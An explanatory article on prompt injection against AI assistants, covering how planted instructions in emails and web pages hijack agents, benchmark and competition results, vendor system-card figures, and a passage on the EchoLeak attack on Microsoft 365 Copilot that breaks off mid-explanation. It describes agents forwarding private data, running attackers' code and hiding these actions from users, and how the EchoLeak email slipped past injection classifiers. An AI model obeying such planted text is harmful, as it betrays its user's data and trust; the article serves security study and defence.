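# Prompt Injection Against AI Assistants: Research Results, Real Attacks, and the Reliability of AI Classification

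## What is prompt injection, and why does it work?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker places instructions in the model's input that neither the software's developer nor its user authorised, and the model follows them. Because the instructions can be ordinary sentences in a web page, email, shared file or chat message, the attacker needs little technical skill and no access to the victim's computer. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks to language-model applications since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis note in *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers construct such instructions.

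### How an assistant's input is put together

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds a token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The model can only take information about the current task into account if it is in that sequence. So before each response, ordinary program code joins several texts end to end: the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, and any material the assistant has fetched, such as search results or emails. Damianakis and Psounis write the result as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the fetched data. The model should follow s and u, and should treat d only as material to read. Most of d is untrusted content, meaning that whoever wrote it has no authority to direct the assistant.

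Developers use labels called role tags to mark where the user's message starts and where a web page or email starts, and training rewards the model for giving each part the authority that its tag calls for. In the vendors' documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the system prompt outranks the user, and fetched material has no authority. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Training makes the model tend to respond to them as intended, but no separate mechanism checks who wrote a sentence before the model acts on it.

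In an invented example, a bookkeeper named Anna uses an agent, a language model that can act through tools. It can read her mailbox and send messages. She asks it for a summary of the morning's seven unread emails. One is from a stranger and appears to be a question about an invoice, but the stranger has added a paragraph in white type on a white background, addressed to any AI that may be reading the mailbox. Posing as the mailbox's owner, the stranger asks the AI to forward her latest password-reset message to an outside address and to leave this out of the summary. Anna cannot see this planted instruction, but the program that fetches her email discards the colours and passes the words to the agent.

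| Order | Text in the sequence | Author | What the developer intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions: the assistant's job, its tools, a reminder that emails are only information | Developer | Follow |
| 2 | Request for a summary | Anna | Follow |
| 3 | First three emails | Various senders | Read |
| 4 | Fourth email, visible question about an invoice | Stranger | Read |
| 5 | Fourth email, hidden paragraph | Stranger | Read. **Point of failure: the model follows it** |
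| 6 | Last three emails | Various senders | Read |
| 7 | The model's continuation | Model | A summary; in the attack, a command to the mail tool comes first |

Once the sequence is complete, the model continues it. Normally, it writes a summary. In a successful attack, it first writes a command to the mail tool, and the surrounding program runs that command because Anna has allowed the assistant to send mail. The program cannot distinguish a command that reflects Anna's wishes from one that reflects the attacker's. The model then accurately summarizes the seven visible messages, and Anna notices nothing. Nobody has stolen a password or exploited a bug in the mail software.

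OpenAI produced a similar result with its own browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. In an internal test described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the product against such attacks.

### Why the labels do not settle the matter

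The reminder in the first row of the table may well help Anna. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes warnings, role labels and delimiters as useful engineering practices, but ones that "do not create a hard security boundary". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside several models to find out why.

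The researchers wrapped the same passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording stayed the same, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on that activity. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output, the label that Anna's emails would carry. If the tag determined how the model represents a text, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave an average probability of 76–88% that they were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output. The models represented the messages according to how they sounded rather than how they were tagged. Anyone can imitate the way users write, even though only the provider's software can insert a genuine role tag.

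In another experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent was summarising, and varied the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Stating that the next passage came from the user was among the most effective ways to make the command register as user text. Such a statement might also work by persuasion, so the trend does not fully isolate the cause, although it persisted when the researchers controlled for the role that the wording declared.

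Experiments with forged reasoning provide better causal evidence. Many current models write notes before they answer and act on those notes as their own conclusions. Ye and colleagues wrote fake notes in a model's style and attached them to harmful requests, and the models complied 61% of the time. When another model rephrased the notes to keep the argument but remove the style, compliance fell to 10%. The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether larger models represent roles more reliably.

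A model may ignore a planted instruction because it correctly represents the text as fetched material, in which case the wording should make no difference, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current models resist injections mostly for the second reason. In their file-upload test, plain injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against most models and 26% of the time against one, but adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. A low success rate can therefore reflect little more than training on similar attacks.

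### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. For example, a customer might talk a shop's support bot into revealing its confidential instructions or recommending a competitor. Indirect prompt injection works through content from a third party, and the user is usually the victim, as Anna was. An attack is harder to classify when a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, because the stranger's words are then part of the user's own message. The vendors' documents give such quoted text no more authority than a web page, and it makes sense to classify the attack by who wrote the words, which makes this one indirect.

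Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the model developer's rules, typically to obtain content the model was trained to refuse. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, which counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. In practice, a jailbreaker gets a forbidden answer, while someone who injects an instruction into Anna's mailbox gets the use of her access.

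Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, because a planted instruction can use jailbreaking techniques, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when it imitates a more privileged role. Usage also varies, and the security firm Pillar Security points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A statistic about "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks by users whose only target is the model's maker.

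### Origins

The data scientist Riley Goodside made the flaw widely known in September 2022. He asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers could build into their products, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and return a taunt as the translation, and the model returned the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reported these examples the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection". Preamble, a security company, states in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it had already reported the flaw privately on 3 May 2022.

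Within days, strangers were using the method on a recruitment start-up's live Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Willison recorded that people made it print nonsense, disclose its instructions and issue a political threat. That November, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) named the two basic outcomes: goal hijacking, in which the model drops its task for the attacker's, and prompt leaking, in which it reveals the developer's instructions. The paper showed that simple handwritten inputs could produce both in GPT-3.

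In all these cases the attacker addressed the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves text where the assistant is likely to find it. The main target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions into parts of their own local test pages that a browser does not display. In one test, they instructed Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. It chatted about the weather, asked a researcher posing as a journalist about his work, and pressed him to follow a link once he had given a name, though the instructions specified none of these tactics. Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them also got through when they were placed in a page.

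The same team built mock applications on GPT-4 to test attacks that Bing Chat's features did not allow. A planted email made a mock assistant read the address book and forward the email to the contacts, so the text could spread between mailboxes like a computer worm. Another instruction made an assistant save it to long-term memory, and it took effect again after a reset. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot was harder to attack. Instructions in code comments could steer its suggestions, but had much less effect inside larger programs. These examples showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed.

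### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates back to the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by inserting a visitor's username directly into its text. A visitor who types punctuation that ends the username, followed by another command, can make the database run that command too. The added command might delete a table of records, for example. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the username separately from the command, which has a placeholder for it, and the database never interprets what fills the placeholder as a command.

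Willison hoped language models could take instructions in one field and data in another. An OpenAI model of the time already had these two fields, but injection through the data field still worked. By April 2023 he thought separating instructions from data was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture language models then used.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads web engineers to expect a similar fix. A database executes commands and stores data, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and marking the data sections are all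 attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Anna's assistant is one because it has permission to send her mail and the stranger does not. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C doubts they can fix this one. He advises them to limit what the model can do and to avoid language models in systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

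This argument is not a proof, and David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Although models predict tokens, some future design or training method might make them respect labels reliably, and several research groups are trying to build one. But better labels would not remove every difficulty. Unlike a database, which doesn't need to understand a username, an assistant must understand an email to be useful, and people sometimes want it to do what an email asks. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who singled out "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" as a riskier kind of request than a narrow errand. A user who asks for that wants the assistant to follow some of the senders' instructions but has not said which.

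OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel still saw no reliable way to enforce boundaries between system prompts, user requests and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Measures and grades of evidence

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same planted instruction can work on one run and fail on the next. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define success as a probability, Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O. Experimenters estimate this probability with the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the objective.

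That rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, fifty attempts give a 64% chance. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, which raises the chance, but a defence that stops one attack may also stop similar ones, which lowers it. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions reached their objective. Most attacks fail, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one to work, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

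Two other measures apply when software has to recognise hostile content. The software may be a detector, which labels text as containing a planted instruction or not, or an AI judge, a language model that approves, scores or classifies things such as adverts, code or job applications. A false negative is a hostile item that the software passes as safe, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags as hostile. Comparing the two error rates can mislead, because the first is a share of hostile items and the second is a share of harmless ones. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, ten of them hostile, and its detector misses 10% of the hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will catch nine attacks, miss one, and raise about a hundred false alarms. A false negative does not always lead to a successful attack, since the assistant may still ignore the planted instruction.

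Reports of prompt injection also differ in what they show about attacks outside the laboratory. The weakest evidence is an attempt, in which someone has found a planted instruction but there is no sign that any model obeyed it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, all of which count as attempts. In a demonstration, researchers make a real product obey an injected instruction, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing Chat and OpenAI did with the resignation email. A case remains a demonstration even if the vendor confirms that the exploit works and it has an official vulnerability number, unless there is evidence that someone used it on a victim.

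An attack counts as effective if an unauthorised outsider made a victim's system obey a planted instruction, regardless of how much damage followed. The attack on the recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which has an entry in the AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), qualifies even though the bot's owner mainly suffered embarrassment.

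## How often do AI assistants obey planted instructions in tests?

Attack success rates vary widely with the model, the setting and the attacker's persistence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant. Developers now report that single attempts succeed about 0.2% of the time in some tests of their newest models, and several per cent of the time in others. Because all these attacks were staged, the rates measure how likely an attack is to work once an agent has read it, but not how often a user's agent will come across one.

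### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo is a free testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It gives an agent simulated accounts in four settings, which are a bank, a travel-booking service, the team chat program Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage. The agent's actions have lasting effects on these accounts, as they would on real ones. For example, a transfer lowers the bank balance. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the framework with 97 user tasks, which its designers combined with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests.

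In one test, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead, while an attacker tries to make it send the user's calendar to an outside server. There are now more than 900 such combinations of user request and attacker goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which gives both of these examples. The designers marked places in the accounts where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. The test program plants the attacker's instruction in one of these places, surrounds it with realistic text, and gives the agent the user's request. The agent sees the planted instruction only when it opens that email or file.

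When the agent stops, ordinary program code examines the accounts. One check looks for the summary in the team lead's inbox, and another looks for calendar data that has left the account. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which used AgentDojo on 13 models, notes that the checks can also use the record of the agent's tool calls. Because the checks are fixed rules, the score does not depend on another language model's judgment.

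Researchers calculate three rates from these checks. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task despite the planted instruction. The third is the attack success rate, with one attempt per test. An agent that never opened an email would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless, so that rate means little without the other two. The agent may also complete both the user's task and the planted one, as happened to Anna, whose accurate summary gave her no reason to look further.

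A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is not capable enough to carry out the attack. Stealing a calendar takes several correct tool calls, and a weak model may try to obey and fail. AgentDojo therefore includes runs that give the agent the attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't complete the task in those runs, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

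InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues published the same year, is simpler. It gives the model a tool response that already contains a planted instruction and checks whether the model calls the tools the attacker wants. Dziemian and colleagues note in their comparison of such tests that it sorts attacks by type of harm. The tools aren't connected to working accounts, so InjecAgent measures whether a model starts to obey the planted instruction, but not whether the agent also completes the user's task.

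### The NIST hijacking study

Developers can train a model to resist a published list of attacks, so a good score on that list may not last. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), demonstrated this in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was among the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

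In the office workspace, the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks its writers had seen. The attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack accounts, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

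These results come from one attempt per test. CAISI also took five attacker goals and tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail. The remaining 20% suggests that some attacks consistently fail against some tasks, and that in those cases an attacker has to change the text instead of resending it.

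The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and emailing a ransom demand. An average gives them equal weight. CAISI singled out making the agent download and run a malicious program, because this had a high success rate and would give the attacker a base for further intrusions. Mass theft of files succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it, since one success could do far more damage than many harmless emails.

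### Public competitions

CAISI's attackers were a small team of specialists. Public competitions involve many more people and let them attack many models at once. Gray Swan, a security company, hosts such competitions on its website, with prize money and sponsorship from AI developers and government institutes. Attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming.

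*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the larger of two such competitions. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused over 62,000 violations of the organisers' rules. Indirect attacks worked far better than direct ones. They made agents take prohibited actions in 36.8% of cases, against 4.2% for direct attacks, and leak confidential information in 29.8%, against 7.8%. These percentages are higher than the overall rate of about 3.4% (62,000 violations in 1.8 million attempts), probably because the organisers calculated them per user session, and one session can contain many attempts.

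The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. With ten tries, the success rate came close to 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition that tested only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants chose a scenario and could see the conversation so far, where their attack text would go, and the exact action it had to cause. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. To succeed, the text had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In other scenarios, agents edited software or operated websites by looking at screenshots and clicking.

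Every model obeyed planted instructions at least sometimes. Anthropic's models were the most resistant, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

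These rates are lower than the rates of obedience, because an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. Code checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model judged whether its final message revealed this. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. When Opus 4.5 carried out the action, it hid it about a quarter of the time, so it must have obeyed in roughly 2% of attempts.

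Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because a real attacker would rarely see the victim's conversation or know which tools the agent has. That is a fair point about access, but the rates are averages over hundreds of people of differing skill, and someone who starts with attacks that already work does much better. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, 53% worked on the Chinese model Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the most resistant model can expect to break most of the others too. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates of 44–81%, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus.

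One template accounted for 63 of the successful attacks in the set. It presented the whole interaction as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score similarly on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how each developer trains its models.

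### How developers train models to prioritise instructions

A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, which doesn't teach it to obey a user and ignore instructions in an email. Developers train it to do that later. In a typical training example, the model receives a system prompt, a user's request and a fetched document containing a planted instruction. The desired response completes the request as though the planted instruction were absent. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make this response more likely and one that obeys the planted instruction less likely. Researchers at OpenAI (Wallace and colleagues) described a version of this method in 2024 and called the order of priority the "instruction hierarchy".

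The examples also have to include instructions that the model should follow. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its download page, and those steps are commands from a third party. A model that learned to ignore every command in fetched text would resist attacks well but fail at this task.

Handwritten attacks soon become too easy for assistants to resist, so developers automate the attacker. OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing. GPT-Red earns rewards for finding weaknesses, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the assistant trains against GPT-Red's attacks while keeping its ability to finish legitimate tasks.

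Google catalogues attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and the public, and uses another system to generate variants of them. It trains its Gemini models to ignore the embedded commands and carry on with the user's request. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attacks now succeed less often and that routine work has not suffered, but gives no rates for either.

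This training makes obedience less likely but not impossible. It also complicates testing, because Ye and colleagues found that models may learn what attacks usually look like instead of who has authority. A model can then do very well against the attacker it trained with but less well against an unfamiliar one. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was included in the 2026 competition. It belonged to a group of freely downloadable models that Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally less robust than the leading commercial ones. It might have done worse without the training, but the training did not make it as robust as the leading commercial models.

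### Results in the latest system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains four sets of results on indirect injection, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) contains two. In the table, a "scenario" is one situation in a test, and it counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with "thinking" on, which means it writes notes before it acts.

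| Model and setting | Who ran the test | Attempts allowed | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: coding, tools and computer use | Anthropic, with attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 per scenario | 2.0% chance of a success | Not reported |
| Opus 5: coding | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
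| Opus 5: computer use | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5: web browsing | Anthropic, with attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| GPT-6 Astra: coding, tools and computer use | Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | Not reported | 8.5% chance of a success |
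| GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's own agent tests | OpenAI, with GPT-Red | Average over single attempts | 0.21% of attempts (card does not specify safeguards) | Not reported separately |

The first Opus 5 row uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from the attacks in a later round of its competitions. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios, for which Anthropic says it selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. One attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The test is static, meaning an attacker with fifteen attempts draws fifteen texts from a fixed list and does not learn from the failures.

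Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, a Gray Swan program that searches for attacks and improves them. The success rate in the coding row depends heavily on how successes are counted. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts, but with 200 attempts they succeeded at least once in nearly a third of the scenarios. A probe, a program that checks fetched text for planted instructions before the model acts on it, reduced that share to a tenth.

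The browsing result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, refers to the zero in the last column. Anthropic obtained that zero with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. Without the probes or the second program, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Auto mode also held the rate at zero for Claude Mythos 5, which obeyed 29.7% of the attacks without these safeguards, so the zero is due at least as much to the safeguards as to the model. Even if future attacks were just like the tested ones, zero failures in 129 scenarios would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

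In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training. Gray Swan's test is more independent. With OpenAI's safeguards on, at least one of fifteen attempts from its list of 1,810 attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. At the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's test, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. This comparison is rough because the scenarios differ, but it fits the suspicion that a model best resists attacks from the system used in its training.

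Google has disclosed less. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family so far. That compares it only with earlier Google models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was later the most vulnerable of the 13 models in the 2026 competition. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

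### Why figures from different cards cannot be ranked

Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, since its rate in the table is lower (2.0% against 8.5%) even though only Astra had extra safeguards. But the two companies' cards cannot establish how much more resistant it is, because the tests differed. Both allowed fifteen attempts and used Gray Swan's attacks, but Anthropic's list had 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810, including some from a newer competition. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. If the same model's rate can differ by seven points between the cards, a gap of similar size between two different models is hard to interpret.

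Even the ranking of models can change with the test. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. Luna was the safest against indirect attacks in OpenAI's own results, which TechRepublic gives as 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. But Luna was the most vulnerable of the three on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Anthropic reports success rates within fifteen attempts of 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

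Claude Opus 4.5's published rates range from 0.5% to 63%, depending on the test and the number of attempts allowed. Its rate was 0.5% in the public competition and 2.5% when the researchers replayed the successful attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred on another Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) reports that attacks in a browser succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards and 1.4% with new safeguards, when the attacker had 100 attempts per scenario.

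Developers also choose what to measure and how to present it. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between an assistant and services such as email. The card reported the share of attacks that failed, while Anthropic reports the share that succeeded. Neither the Opus 5 nor the Astra results include the utility rates that AgentDojo would supply for the same runs. Auto mode stopped every browser attack, but Anthropic's table does not show how many legitimate actions it blocked.

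Comparisons within one test are more reliable because every model faces the same attacks, but they can still mislead. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. It also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because participants had developed some of the attacks against it.

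### Progress, and whether the problem can be solved

The best evidence of improvement comes from a single developer repeating a test on successive models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards, which would be 11 of 14. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 1 of 14 against Opus 5. In the browser, the share of successful attempts fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. These changes are too large to be explained by chance.

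These results may still overstate Opus 5's resistance. For the coding test, Anthropic had Shade develop attacks against older models and then used them on Opus 5. The attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, but the drop could partly reflect attacks that suited the older models better. This concern applies less to the computer-use test, where Shade worked on the test scenarios directly.

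Customers cannot assume that a newer model will be more resistant in every setting. The browser rate without safeguards was 5.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, according to VentureBeat, but 29.7% for the later Mythos 5.

The developers made their most cautious statements before the latest results. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". In December, OpenAI said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In April 2026, Gavish wrote for Google that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

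The new figures do not refute these statements, because the two use different standards. Parameterised queries solved SQL injection by making a whole class of attack impossible, whatever the attacker types. A success rate of 0.2% only measures how a model responds to one collection of attacks. A different kind of attack may succeed far more often, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests shows. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that low rates add up when agents process thousands of outside texts a day.

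By a less demanding standard, the problem would be solved once attacks became so unreliable that criminals preferred other methods. Spam still exists, for example, but most people can use email without much trouble. Opus 5's results move in that direction, and on this view OpenAI's and Google's statements could remain true for decades without mattering much to ordinary users. Whether that happens depends on how hard it is to find a new attack that works. The steady success rate in the 2026 competition suggests that this was still easy against the models of that time, most of which are now two or more versions old.

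Testers are running out of attacks that produce different results for the best models. Anthropic has retired the benchmark from the 2025 competition because its models scored at or near the best possible result, and OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for the same reason. Anthropic also used to report results from paying outsiders to attack each new model directly, but it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the model's card.

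## What have researchers made commercial assistants do?

AgentDojo and the public competitions measure how often agents follow injected instructions under controlled conditions. Security researchers also attack commercial products and report the flaws to vendors. Since 2024 they have made assistants send private emails and files to outside servers, start video calls, switch on household devices, store false memories and run an attacker's code. Vendors have fixed most of these flaws, but many of the fixes blocked one path by which data left the product and did little to make the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

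These demonstrations don't measure how often criminals succeed. The researchers choose the target and the user's question, can revise an attack until it works, and rarely publish their failures.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adding the most relevant passages to the model's input. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot give away private data. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

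"Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The attack worked only if the victim asked Copilot something that made it fetch the attacker's email.

The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifiers, which screened text for "cross-prompt injection attacks" (XPIA), the company's term for indirect prompt injection, and should have stopped planted instructions before they reached the model. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that relies on public material and did not reproduce the attack, describes the kind of email the classifiers would have flagged. Such an email greets Copilot by name, tells it to disregard its earlier instructions and gives it an address to send data to. Aim's email was phrased as a request to the employee who received it, with none of these features and no mention of AI.

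That phrasing is hard to filter because colleagues and suppliers constantly ask each other to gather information, and a classifier that flagged every such request would block much of a company's ordinary mail. Ravia calls such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train classifiers on. The explanation is plausible, but the people offering it could see only which emails got through, not how the classifiers reached their decisions.

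Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Such search systems commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar topics get similar lists. They then fetch the passages whose lists are closest to the question's list. A short email on one topic would match few questions, so Aim wrote a very long one, which the search system would divide into chunks. Each chunk began as a guide to a routine office matter, such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the planted instruction. An employee who asked about any of these matters could cause Copilot to retrieve the instruction.

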